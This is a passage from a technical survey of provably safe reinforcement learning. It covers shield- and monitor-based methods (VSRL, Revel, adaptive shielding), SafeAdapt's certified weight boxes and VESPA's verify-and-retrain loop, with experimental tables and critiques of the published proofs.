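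The second theorem also requires an exact monitor, one that accepts an action if and only if it is safe. The safety theorem requires only that every accepted action be safe. In the cart example, suppose the disturbance never exceeds 0.02. The action +0.15 at x = 0.8 is then safe, because the cart can reach at most 0.97, but the monitor still blocks it. VSRL's allowance for detector error also blocks some safe actions whenever an obstacle is farther away than the worst case. If the monitor blocks safe actions, even an ideal learner converges only to the best policy that the monitor permits.

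*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) calls a shield *sound* if every policy it admits is safe, and *optimal* if it admits every safe policy. It proves soundness and approximate optimality for a model that gives a range of possible transition probabilities instead of exact values. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a related optimality result for exact probabilities, provided that some policy keeps the probability of a violation strictly below the allowed limit. Both papers call a policy "safe" if it stays within such a limit, even if violations remain possible.

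### The experiments

Hunt and colleagues compared VSRL with plain PPO in four simulated environments. Besides the game with crosses and circles, they used cruise control behind another car, a search for a goal among obstacles, and a cleaning task with a deliberate flaw in its rewards. In the cleaning task, hitting an obstacle removes it and scatters new litter, which the agent can then collect for more reward. The table gives the median of at least four runs:

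| Environment | Final return, PPO | Final return, VSRL | Unsafe actions in training, PPO | Unsafe actions in training, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses and circles | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Goal among obstacles | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Cleaning | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

The safety theorem predicts the zeros, so they mainly confirm that the detector was accurate enough for these simple drawings. The returns are more informative. In cruise control, the learner did better with the monitor, probably because it didn't have to crash to find out which actions to avoid. In the goal and cleaning tasks, neither method learned to perform well, so their similar returns are weak evidence of how much reward a capable agent would lose by staying safe. PPO also gained nothing from the flaw in the cleaning task, so the experiment barely tested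 whether VSRL gives up reward when unsafe behaviour would earn more.

### A safe system with an unsafe network inside

The certificate covers each policy π_i, which is the network after i updates combined with the detector, the monitor and the replacement rule. The network alone has no certificate, even at the end of training.

VSRL's replacement rule somewhat discourages the network from proposing unsafe actions, because a random safe action is usually worse than the best one. This effect disappears when only one safe action is left. If a car can avoid a crash only by braking fully, VSRL replaces every rejected proposal with full braking. The network receives the same reward whatever it proposes, so the reward doesn't teach it to brake. The network may therefore be least reliable in the most dangerous states.

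Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield running after training. They consider penalising the learner each time the shield corrects a proposal, but point out that this does not guarantee that the final policy will avoid unsafe actions. An operator who removes the shield to save computing time, or copies the network to another machine without it, loses the safety guarantee.

### What a fixed monitor costs

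The main objection to a fixed monitor is that its worst-case model never changes. Even if the learner later collects thousands of measurements showing that the model's limits are too strict, the monitor keeps blocking the same safe actions.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measures this drawback and presents a way to reduce it. In one example, a train must stop before a given point, but its exact braking strength is unknown. At 20 m/s, a train with a guaranteed deceleration of 0.5 m/s² needs 400 m to stop, while one with 0.8 m/s² needs 250 m. Feng and colleagues leave the guaranteed deceleration as a symbol in the proof. During operation, a statistical procedure raises its value as measurements arrive, and the monitor lets the train brake later. The proof also ensures that a permitted state stays permitted as knowledge of the brakes improves.

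They compared this adaptive monitor with the same monitor held fixed, and with no monitor:

| Task | Crashes in training, no monitor | Return, no monitor | Return, fixed monitor | Return, adaptive monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly route | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
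| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Neither monitor allowed any crashes. The fixed monitor reduced the return by about a third or more in every task, and it made the bridge task impossible because it could not use information about the bridge's location. The adaptive monitor recovered most of the lost return, but its guarantee is weaker because measurements are noisy and each new estimate has a small chance of being wrong. The system keeps the total of these chances within a fixed limit. For the hilly route, the permitted probability of any failure during all of training was one in a thousand.

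A fixed monitor also requires someone to build a trustworthy model first. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their approach and argue that it is unavoidable. The later *ProSh* (2025) needs no model, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate called the backup critic. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the shield from a model that it keeps updating with new data.

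Despite these objections, a fixed monitor has the advantage that one proof covers every later policy. The proof holds after a million updates, or if an engineer replaces the learner with a different algorithm. Each step still requires some work, but in experiments by Feng and colleagues, monitoring and estimation together added at most 15% to the training time. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reduces the programming effort, with a shield that an ordinary Python training script computes once before learning starts. Revel, which Anderson and colleagues compare with a fixed shield, gives up the one-time proof so that the safe policy can improve along with the learner.

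## A monitor verified again as learning proceeds: Revel

VSRL fixes its invariant before the first episode, and the learner stays inside it throughout training. Anderson and colleagues designed Revel so that the permitted space can change as the learner improves. Several times in each run, Revel replaces its safe policy with a better one and proves a new invariant for it. The environment model P# does not change.

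In every state, Revel's policy h chooses between a neural network f and a shield g:

h(s) = f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, and g(s) otherwise

Here φ is an inductive invariant of the shield, and the monitor checks the condition. Anderson and colleagues call such a policy *neurosymbolic* because it combines a network with a short formula that a verifier can analyse. The triple (g, φ, f) describes the policy completely.

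### What a larger invariant allows

The cart on its track, with x′ = x + u + w and the same limits as before, gives a numerical example of the gain. Suppose every episode starts between −0.7 and 0.7, and the reward at each step is the cart's distance from the middle. The first shield is again u = −0.5x. A verifier that works forward from the start states finds that the cart never leaves [−0.7, 0.7] under this shield, so this interval becomes φ.

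At x = 0.6, the action +0.1 takes the cart to between 0.6 and 0.8. Part of this range lies outside φ, so the monitor blocks the action and the shield pushes the cart back to between 0.2 and 0.4. The monitor accepts only actions with |x + u| ≤ 0.6. If the disturbance averages zero, no policy that uses this monitor can earn more than about 0.6 reward per step in the long run.

Suppose that Revel later finds a shield that pushes the cart outward:

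u = −0.5x + 0.4 if x ≥ 0, and u = −0.5x − 0.4 if x < 0

From x = 1, this shield takes the cart no farther than 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1, so [−1, 1] is an invariant. The action +0.1 at x = 0.6 now passes, and the network can hold the cart at an average distance of 0.9. Interventions also reduce the reward less. Running alone, the old shield brings the cart to within 0.2 of the middle, while the new one lets it settle between 0.6 and 1 away.

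In this small example, [−1, 1] was an invariant of the old shield too, and an engineer could have supplied it by hand. The forward analysis missed it because the cart never goes that far under the old shield.

### Lift, update and project

Revel adapts its training loop from PROPEL, a method that *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) introduced for policies written as short programs. Such programs are easier to read and verify than networks, but they are hard to improve with gradients because many have none. PROPEL therefore takes gradient steps in a larger space, where a policy is the sum of a program and a network, and then looks for the program that best imitates the result. This alternation is a form of *mirror descent*, an optimisation method that steps freely in a large space and projects back onto a smaller one.

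Verma and colleagues tested PROPEL in a car-racing simulator. On one track, a simple hand-written controller took 313 seconds per lap, and the programs that PROPEL derived from it took 94. DDPG, a standard method for training networks with continuous actions, took 79 seconds but crashed in 24% of runs, against 4% for PROPEL. However, PROPEL has no safety requirement. It adds the outputs of a program and a network, whereas Revel uses the monitor to choose between them.

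Revel starts from a hand-built shield and an invariant for it. Each cycle then has the following parts.

**Lift** adds a network to the current shield and trains it to imitate g with DAgger, a procedure that runs the imitator, records what g would have done in the states the imitator reaches, and trains again on the enlarged data. The copy is never exact, and a conference reviewer of the paper by Anderson and colleagues worried that this could make the lifted policy unsafe, but withdrew the objection after discussion. The monitor checks the network's action at every step and the shield has not changed, so a bad copy can reduce reward but can't invalidate the safety proof.

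**Update** improves the network by ordinary policy-gradient steps and leaves the shield and the invariant alone:

(g, φ, f) becomes (g, φ, f + η∇_F J)

Here η is the step size and ∇_F J is the gradient of the return with respect to the network only. Thousands of these steps may occur between projections. Every network these steps produce runs behind the same monitor, so one proof covers all of them.

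**Project** searches for a safe shield that behaves as much like the updated policy as possible, and computes an invariant for it. The next cycle starts from this shield and invariant.

None of these operations needs a proof about a neural network. Such a proof must cover the network's output in every state of a region, and Anderson and colleagues report that leading tools could not verify any of their benchmark networks within half an hour. The monitor needs the network's output only in the current state, where f(s) is a list of numbers to insert into P#. Only projection calls the verifier, and the shield it passes to the verifier is made of linear formulas, so a larger network does not make the proofs harder.

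Every new invariant contains the start states, so Revel can switch shields safely between episodes. But the new invariant does not have to contain the old one. Projection selects the shield that imitates best, whatever the size of its invariant, so the monitor may later block an action it used to accept. The adaptive monitor by Feng and colleagues provably never does this.

### How projection finds a safe shield

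A shield in Revel is a list of linear rules, each with its own region of the state space. Linear inequalities define the regions, and within a region the action is a linear function of the state plus a constant. Projection begins with the current shield and repeats these steps a fixed number of times:

1. Choose a region by a heuristic and cut it in two with a sampled plane.
2. In each half, start from the old rule and adjust it to imitate the network, without leaving the set of rules that the verifier has proved safe.
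3. Substitute the two new rules for the old one, and keep the resulting shield if it is closer to the updated policy than the best shield so far.

The second step is the difficult one, because a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" gives a gradient method no direction to follow. Revel therefore verifies a box of parameter values around the current rule before it moves. The box is large enough to contain every possible next gradient step. Revel searches it for unsafe rules, trims it to exclude any it finds, and repeats until the verifier can prove every remaining rule safe. It then takes the gradient step. If the step would leave the trimmed box, Revel moves the rule to the nearest point inside. It draws the next box around the new rule.

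The verifier uses *abstract interpretation*, which tracks simply shaped sets of states, such as intervals, instead of individual states. At each step, it computes a set guaranteed to contain every possible next state. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system can't reach one. But the sets usually include some states the system can't reach, so the verifier also rejects some safe rules.

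To see how the cart could get its new shield, suppose the network has learned to propose outward pushes, even though the monitor keeps blocking them near 0.6. Projection cuts the track at x = 0 and considers rules of the form u = −0.5x + b in the right half, starting from b = 0. A gradient step can change b by up to 0.25, so the first box runs from −0.25 to 0.25. From x = 0.7, the cart's worst-case next position is 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.7, so it stays within the old interval and the whole box passes.

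The network pushes outward, so the imitation step raises b to 0.25, and the next box runs from 0 to 0.5. With b = 0.5, the cart could go from 0.7 to 0.95 and then to 1.075, which is unsafe. Revel trims the box, say to the range from 0 to 0.4. At b = 0.4, the cart can approach 1 but never exceed it, so the trimmed box passes. Imitation would raise b to 0.5, but the box limits it to 0.4.

The cart had never gone beyond 0.7 during training, but the new shield may take it almost to 1. SafeOpt would have had to take measurements near the edge of its certified set before expanding it. Revel doesn't need those measurements because P# already describes what can happen there.

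Anderson and colleagues recompute the box at every step because computing the entire set of safe rules in advance is intractable. Their boxes cover only a thin tube around the path of the gradient steps. When the verifier can prove the full box safe, the safety requirement doesn't restrict the step. But a rule can move only through overlapping boxes of safe rules. If unsafe rules separate two groups of good ones, small steps within a region can't cross the gap, much as SafeOpt can't cross from one safe interval to another.

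### The regret bound

The objective also requires the last policy to be the best safe one. Anderson and colleagues address this with a bound on *regret*, the average shortfall in return compared with a chosen reference policy. Written for a return J that the learner maximises, it is

J(g*) − E[ (1/T) Σ_t J(g_t) ] = O( σ√(1/T + ε) + β + L_J ζ )

The left side compares the T shields that Revel produces, g_1 to g_T, with the best safe shield g* in the symbolic class. The O on the right means that constant factors are missing. The terms are as follows:

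- σ² bounds the variance of the gradient estimates.
- ε bounds the projection error, the distance between the shield that projection finds and the best available imitation.
- β bounds the bias that sampling introduces into the gradient.
- ζ bounds the probability that the shield acts at any given step.
- L_J limits how quickly the gradient of J changes from one policy to another.

The general form of the bound comes from PROPEL. Verma and colleagues show that projection errors and gradient bias do not accumulate over the cycles, which they attribute to assuming a convex objective. More cycles reduce the first term, but never below σ√ε, which is 0.1σ when ε = 0.01. Revel's experiments used only five new shields, for which √(1/T) alone is 0.45, so the bound gives little assurance about runs of that length.

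The term with ζ is new in Revel. Whenever the shield acts, the action the network proposes has no effect on what happens next, so that step contributes nothing to the gradient. The estimate gets closer to the gradient of ordinary reinforcement learning as the shield acts less often.

This term is too small. The proof must bound the difference between the full gradient and the gradient for the network alone. This difference includes a covariance between the gradient and an indicator Z, which is 1 when the network acts and 0 when the shield does. The proof bounds the covariance by a constant and then drops the constant from the final line, although it doesn't shrink with ζ. The proof is easy to repair, since the variance of Z is at most ζ and the covariance is therefore at most proportional to √ζ. But if the shield acts at 1% of steps, ζ is 0.01 and √ζ is 0.1, so the corrected bound can be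 considerably weaker.

Even with this repair, the theorem does not show that Revel reaches the optimum of its stated objective. The reference policy g* is the best in a class of piecewise linear shields, and a network behind a monitor may do better than any of them. The left side of the bound is an average over all the shields g_t, so the last one could be worse than the average. The bound also applies to these shields, while the combinations h_t control the system during training.

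Convexity is the hardest assumption to accept. For a return, the corresponding property is concavity, which means that a mixture of two policies, made by averaging their actions, must earn at least the average of their returns. One of Revel's benchmarks, obstacle2, puts an unsafe square between a robot and its goal. The robot can go up and then right, or right and then up, with equal success. If it averages the two actions, it heads diagonally for the square and earns less than it would on either route. Anyone who trains a neural policy faces similar difficulties, but most people who do so do not claim to find the best policy.

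### The experiments

Anderson and colleagues tested Revel on ten simulated control tasks:

- **mountain-car:** an underpowered car rocks back and forth to climb the hill on the right, without going over the crest on the left.
- **road, road-2d, noisy-road and noisy-road-2d:** a car drives to a set position within a speed limit. The task has one-dimensional and two-dimensional versions, with and without noise.
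- **obstacle and obstacle2:** a robot travels to a goal past an unsafe area, which is off to the side in the first task and directly in the way in the second.
- **car-racing:** the robot goes around an obstacle and back to its starting point.
- **pendulum:** a motor swings a pendulum upright while keeping its angular velocity within a bound.
- **acc:** a car follows another as closely as possible without hitting it. The task adapts Fulton and Platzer's cruise control to continuous actions.

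The experiments compared Revel with DDPG, which received a penalty for each violation; with CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization), which is designed to keep the expected number of violations below a limit at every update; and with a version of Revel that never changes its first shield. Each method had five runs per task, each lasting 100,000 to 400,000 steps.

Revel's return matched or exceeded DDPG's on seven of the ten tasks and was clearly higher on car-racing. Revel beat CPO on four tasks and was slightly worse on two. It also beat the static shield on four tasks, but by a large margin only on noisy-road and mountain-car. On the other six, repeated verification did not improve return over the static shield's.

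Sample paths from obstacle2 and acc show how the changing shield helps. On obstacle2, the static version avoids the unsafe square but turns abruptly where the shield takes over, while Revel's path is smoother. On acc, the static version brakes first and leaves the longest gap. Revel closes the gap faster and brakes later without a collision. DDPG and CPO brake too late and crash.

The next table gives the average number of violations per run for the two unverified methods, and the time Revel spent on its network and its shields. Revel provably has zero violations on every task.

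| Task | Violations, DDPG | Violations, CPO | Revel, network updates (s) | Revel, shield synthesis (s) | Share of time on shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mountain-car | 0 | 3.6 | 1,900 | 5,315 | 73.7% |
| road | 0 | 0 | 954 | 9,401 | 90.8% |
| road-2d | 113.4 | 70.8 | 1,015 | 19,492 | 95.1% |
| noisy-road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 962 | 12,793 | 93.0% |
| noisy-road-2d | 107.4 | 0 | 935 | 25,514 | 96.5% |
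| obstacle | 12.4 | 1.0 | 4,332 | 27,818 | 86.5% |
| obstacle2 | 96.0 | 118.6 | 4,365 | 21,661 | 83.2% |
| pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906.0 | 1,292 | 113 | 8.0% |
| acc | 4.0 | 673.0 | 1,097 | 56 | 4.9% |
| car-racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 4,361 | 15,892 | 78.5% |

DDPG and CPO each had violations on eight tasks. CPO's 9,906 violations on pendulum amount to about one for every ten training steps. Neither method had any on road, so in these runs there were no violations for the certificate to prevent on that task.

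Anderson and colleagues lowered CPO's tolerance from 25 violations to 1. If that limit applies to each episode, a run of 1,000 full-length episodes could contain about 1,000 violations and still comply. By this measure, CPO exceeded its limit only on noisy-road and pendulum. On the other tasks, the difference between CPO's and Revel's violation counts comes mostly from their different definitions of "safe".

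Verification takes most of the computing time. Outside pendulum and acc, where the safety properties are simple, Revel spent an average of 87% of its training time on shield synthesis. On obstacle, each of the five new shields took about an hour and a half, compared with eleven seconds on acc. According to the conference's summary of the reviews of the paper by Anderson and colleagues, the method's major drawback is its slow updates, but few methods can guarantee safety during training while enlarging the set of safe policies.

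### What the certificate depends on

All of Revel's proofs depend on P#, which Anderson and colleagues built by hand for every task. Their verifier needs piecewise linear models, so they put straight-line bounds above and below every curved function. For an angle θ between 0 and π/2, for instance, sin θ lies between 2θ/π and θ. At θ = 1, the true value is 0.84 and the bounds are 0.64 and 1. The verifier must prove safety for every value between the bounds, so it rejects some controllers that would be safe on the real pendulum.

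Revel also never corrects P# from experience, so although it overcomes the limits of a fixed shield, it still has the limits of a fixed model. The adaptive monitor by Feng and colleagues addresses these remaining limits.

The proofs in the experiments also cover a limited time. For each task, they show that a policy starting in φ can't reach an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, whereas full worst-case safety has no such limit. A bound as long as an episode is enough for training in episodes, but a car that keeps driving afterwards needs a longer bound.

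It is also unclear how well the approach scales. One reviewer of the paper by Anderson and colleagues pointed out that a system with many state variables may need very many linear regions. Another noted that somebody must build the first shield by hand. PROPEL also depends on its starting point. Verma and colleagues found that it often finished difficult tracks when it started from a simple hand-written program, but failed on several when it started from a trained network.

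### Work since Revel

Several later systems also renew the shield during learning, but without a handwritten model. Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, three of Revel's four inventors, did this with SPICE. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2022) presents SPICE as a statistical method without a worst-case guarantee. VELM, which Wang and Zhu describe in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, is closer to Revel's design. It learns equations of motion from data, derives a linear controller from the network, proves the controller safe under those equations, and uses it as the shield.

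VELM avoids Revel's cutting planes by giving the controller a separate linear rule for each time step. It also replaces the boxes with a numerical score for how far the worst reachable state goes past the safety limit. VELM perturbs the controller's parameters at random and reruns the verifier to find out how to lower the score. Training continues until the score is zero and the imitation error has stopped falling.

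Wang and Zhu tested VELM on ten tasks, six of them from Revel's set, and counted 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than with SPICE. The shield supplied between 1% of actions, on a task with a swinging pole, and 49%, on a model of a molecular network. VELM places no safety requirement on its first policy, which has to collect data before any model exists. The guarantee for later policies weakens as the number of steps grows. If the learned equations miss the true next state with probability at most 0.001 per step, the probability of staying safe for 100 steps is at least 90%.

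Another line of work improves the response when the monitor rejects an action. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which shares an author with Revel, a planner chooses each recovery action when it is needed, and the network learns from these choices. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) focuses on small programs that guard a neural policy while it runs, and cites Revel as an example of using a shield's interventions to improve the policy during training. Static shields are still used, for instance in the 2026 toolkit from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*.

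Later research has also weakened the premise that verifying networks repeatedly during training is infeasible. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train neural controllers to be provably safe for a limited number of steps, and increase that number as training proceeds. Successive networks differ only slightly, so the verifier can reuse results from earlier runs. On five control problems, they proved safety over periods up to ten times longer than earlier methods could. The proofs apply to the trained controllers and do not guarantee that every intermediate policy is safe to run.

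## Certifying a region of network weights: SafeAdapt

VSRL and Revel use a monitor to check a neural network's actions, but they don't certify the network itself. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does. Before training starts, its method finds a box of weights in which every network is safe. Training can then change the weights freely within the box, and the policy needs no monitor when it runs.

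Anisimov and colleagues designed SafeAdapt for *continual learning*, in which an agent that has mastered one task goes on to learn another. For example, if a delivery robot that knows one building has to learn a second, ordinary training there can erase what its network learned in the first, including where the stairs are. SafeAdapt guarantees only that the agent stays safe on the first task, called the *source* task, whatever it learns later. A shield could also block unsafe actions in the first building, but they argue that this may hide the forgetting instead of preventing it.

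### From forbidden actions to a box

The engineer supplies a function U(s, a), which is 1 if action a in state s has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step, and 0 otherwise. She does not need a full model of the environment. On a frozen lake, for example, she only needs to know that the agent must not step towards an adjacent hole. A state is *safety-critical* if U is 1 for at least one action there, and a policy counts as safe if its most likely action in every safety-critical state has U = 0.

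These labels account only for the next step, so the proof also assumes that every safety-critical state has a permitted action. The hot water tank from the work on shielding would violate this assumption unless the engineer also forbade the earlier actions that make an overflow unavoidable. Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking the labels from a shield, which also accounts for later steps.

SafeAdapt has three phases:

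1. List every safety-critical state with its permitted actions.
2. Find a box around the source network's weights in which every network is safe in every listed state.
3. Train on the new task with any gradient method, and after each step clip the weights back into the box.

Clipping treats each weight separately. If the box allows a weight between 0.8 and 1.2 and a gradient step takes it to 1.3, SafeAdapt sets it to 1.2. Revel also verifies boxes of parameters, but it computes a new small box around a linear rule at every gradient step, whereas SafeAdapt computes one box for a whole network.

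The source network must itself pass the safety test, or no box around it can be certified, so in the experiments Anisimov and colleagues first fine-tuned it on the permitted actions.

### Interval bound propagation

A box contains infinitely many networks, so a computer can't test them one by one. *Interval bound propagation* covers them all at once by doing the network's arithmetic with intervals instead of numbers.

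Take a tiny network in a single safety-critical state with one permitted and one forbidden action. Its hidden unit has the value h = max(0, w). The permitted action gets the score p·h and the forbidden one gets q·h, and the network prefers the higher score. The source weights are w = 1, p = 2 and q = 0.5. If each weight may move by up to 0.3, the intervals are:

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
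|---|---|---|
| h | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Score of the permitted action | 1.7 × 0.7 = 1.19 | 2.3 × 1.3 = 2.99 |
| Score of the forbidden action | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 |

The lowest score of the permitted action is above the highest score of the forbidden one, so every network in the box gives the permitted action a higher score.

The method is pessimistic because it compares a score computed with h = 0.7 to a score computed with h = 1.3, and no single network has both values. In this example, it can certify movements of up to a third, although the networks stay safe for any movement below 0.75. The method is more pessimistic for deeper networks, since each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide. More precise methods exist, but they take more computation.

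SafeAdapt takes its box search from Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, who developed it to stop classifiers from forgetting earlier tasks. Computing the bounds takes at most four times as long as running the network normally. If α_i is the distance that weight i may move in either direction, the search solves

maximise Σ_i log α_i, subject to: the lowest safety score in the box is at least δ

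The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the box's volume, apart from a constant. In the tiny network, the largest box the method can certify lets w move by about 0.21, p by 0.62 and q by 0.40. Its volume is about 40% greater than that of the best equal-sided box. The weight w has the least room because it affects both scores. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the same in real networks, where the early layers affect everything after them. In a deep enough network, the weights in those layers may hardly be able to move.

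The search uses a primal-dual method, which can overshoot the safety limit. This is harmless because SafeAdapt checks the finished box separately before anyone runs a policy that relies on it.

A large box is not always useful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the best boxes for learning the next task appeared early in the search, and that later growth seemed to go to weights with little effect on the output. In one digit-recognition test, a classifier restricted to an ordinary box reached an accuracy of only 0.20 on its second task. They then used a little data from that task to choose which weights to leave free to change, and froze the other 82.5%. Accuracy rose to 0.73, though it varied widely between runs. SafeAdapt maximizes only the box's volume, so it does not favor directions that are useful for the next task.

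### The safety threshold

As in Revel, a yes-or-no verdict gives the search no gradient, so SafeAdapt works with the total probability P of all permitted actions. Suppose there are k of them and

P > k/(k + 1)

The average probability of a permitted action is then above 1/(k + 1), so the probability of at least one permitted action must be too. The forbidden actions share the remaining probability, which is less than 1/(k + 1), so none of them can reach that level. The most likely action must therefore be permitted.

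With k = 3, the threshold is 0.75. At P = 0.76, some permitted action has a probability of at least 0.253, while the forbidden actions total 0.24. At P = 0.74, the result depends on how the probability is spread. If there is one forbidden action, with probability 0.26, then permitted probabilities of 0.50, 0.12 and 0.12 are safe, but 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 are not.

A value below the threshold is therefore inconclusive, as Anisimov and colleagues explain. But item 4 of their Proposition 1 implies that every policy below the threshold is unsafe. An example in their appendix disproves this, with one permitted action at probability 0.25 and four forbidden actions at 0.1875 each. The permitted action is the most likely, even though 0.25 is below the threshold of 0.5 for k = 1. The safety theorem is unaffected because it relies only on item 3, which was derived above.

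Below the threshold, raising P can make a policy unsafe. If two permitted actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and a forbidden one has 0.40, the policy is safe with P = 0.60. If the permitted probabilities shift to 0.38 and 0.23 and the forbidden one to 0.39, P rises to 0.61, but the forbidden action becomes the most probable and the policy is unsafe. SafeAdapt therefore imposes the threshold as a hard limit instead of only rewarding a high P.

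It also applies one threshold to all states, based on the state with the most permitted actions. On a grid with four moves, a state with a single permitted move may have to meet a threshold of 0.75 when 0.5 would be enough. To offset this, SafeAdapt sharpens the probabilities before testing them, which increases the lead of the most likely action without changing which action is most likely. In the experiments, the sharpening factor was the smallest value between 10 and 1,000 at which the source network passed. With a factor of 10, the probability of the permitted action in the appendix example rises from 0.25 to 0.82.

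### Two grid worlds

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on two small grids. In Frozen Lake, the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, and the second task moves the holes. In Poisoned Apple, it collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, and the second task moves the apples. All the learners used PPO. One had no constraint, and another used EWC (Elastic Weight Consolidation), which penalises changes to weights that were important for the first task but guarantees nothing. The table gives averages over ten runs:

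| Task and method | Critical states handled safely, old task | Safe episodes, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, before adaptation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake, no constraint | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, before adaptation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.96 | −0.04 |
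| Poisoned Apple, no constraint | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

On Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt kept every episode safe and learned the new task as well as the unconstrained agent did. Only a tenth of the unconstrained agent's episodes on the old lake were safe. It still handled 88% of the critical states safely, so its few mistakes were evidently on its route. The test was fairly easy because the network's input includes a marker for the current task, which lets the network learn a separate behaviour for each lake.

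Poisoned Apple has no such marker, but the input shows where the poisoned apples are. The unconstrained agent made mistakes only in states that it did not visit, so the certificate prevented no harm in these runs. It also did not preserve skill on the old task, where SafeAdapt's reward fell by more than half, just as the unconstrained agent's did.

A further test used larger lakes:

| Lake | Critical states handled safely, no constraint | Same, EWC | Same, SafeAdapt | SafeAdapt's reward, old task | SafeAdapt's reward, new task |
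|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 × 6 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Both other methods earned the full reward of 1.00 on the new task at every size, so the box may have begun to reduce the reward at 8 × 8, but the evidence is weak. Each run earns either 0 or 1, so ten runs can't average 0.88. The reported mean and spread fit seven successes in eight runs, in which case a single failed run would account for the whole drop. Anisimov and colleagues also used the same network and training settings for every lake, and note that larger lakes might need a larger network.

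### What the certificate leaves out

SafeAdapt's theorem covers every network in the training sequence, but only when the network always takes its most likely action, and only on the old task. During training, PPO picks actions at random according to the network's probabilities, and it does so on the new task. The theorem therefore does not meet the objective of Anderson and colleagues.

Choosing actions at random makes a large difference. In the appendix example, the permitted action is the most likely one, and the state passes the test after sharpening, but an agent that samples from the original probabilities would take a forbidden action three times out of four. The training settings for Frozen Lake included a bonus for randomness.

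The certificate also does not cover the new task's dangers. The agent may fall into any number of new holes while it learns where they are, and Anisimov and colleagues do not report how often it did. Their certificate would help with exploration if the dangers stayed the same and only the goal changed, such as a new delivery address in the same building. The learner would still have to avoid random actions, but it could explore by trying different weights inside the box, because every network there is safe when it takes its most likely action. Anisimov and colleagues did not test this.

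Anisimov and colleagues also state that the box may contain no good policy for either task. Suppose the network has no task marker, and the only route to the new goal requires stepping from a square next to an old hole toward that hole. No network in the box makes that move, so training within the box can't produce a policy that reaches the goal. In other cases a good safe policy exists, but the box excludes it because interval bound propagation is too conservative. A second box around the adapted network might then help, but SafeAdapt computes only one.

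The proof also needs a complete list of safety-critical states. The list is short for a grid of 64 squares, but a robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states. Anisimov and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Checking after training: VESPA

A more common approach is to train first and verify afterwards. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) repeats these two steps in a loop. Its policies are decision trees, which choose an action through a series of comparisons such as "is the speed above 0.3?". The verifier starts with the set of all start states and cuts it along these comparisons into pieces, so that the tree takes a single action on each piece. It then uses a known model of the environment to move each piece forward, and repeats this for up to 200 steps.

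If a piece ends in a violation, the verifier traces it back to earlier states. VESPA then trains the tree with half of the episodes starting from those states, and verifies it again. VESPA's verifier, like Revel's, can raise false alarms, but its "safe" verdicts are proofs.

König and colleagues tested VESPA on MountainCarContinuous, a version of the mountain-car task from Revel's experiments. "Safe" here means that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps from every start position, so the property is about success more than harm. None of the 12 initial trees had a full proof. After at most five rounds, 53 of 60 runs ended with a full proof, compared with 46 of 60 when the same loop ran without using the counterexamples.

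CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, was harder. VESPA raised the average number of steps proved safe from 64 to at least 93, compared with 85 without counterexamples. No run was proved safe for all 200 steps, and the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs. The average return fell from 496 to 423.

The CartPole work also gives a good reason to prefer proofs to testing. One tree with a nearly perfect average return failed from 12 of 100 million sampled start states, and a test of a thousand episodes would almost certainly miss those failures.

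VESPA ensures only that the final policy is safe. The trees that collect its training data have no certificate, and on CartPole it deliberately starts episodes up to ten steps before a predicted failure, which is acceptable only in a simulator. A method that checks policies after training them also needs something to run when a check fails or doesn't finish. SafeAdapt avoids this problem because clipping ensures in advance that the next network will pass.

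### How large a network can be verified

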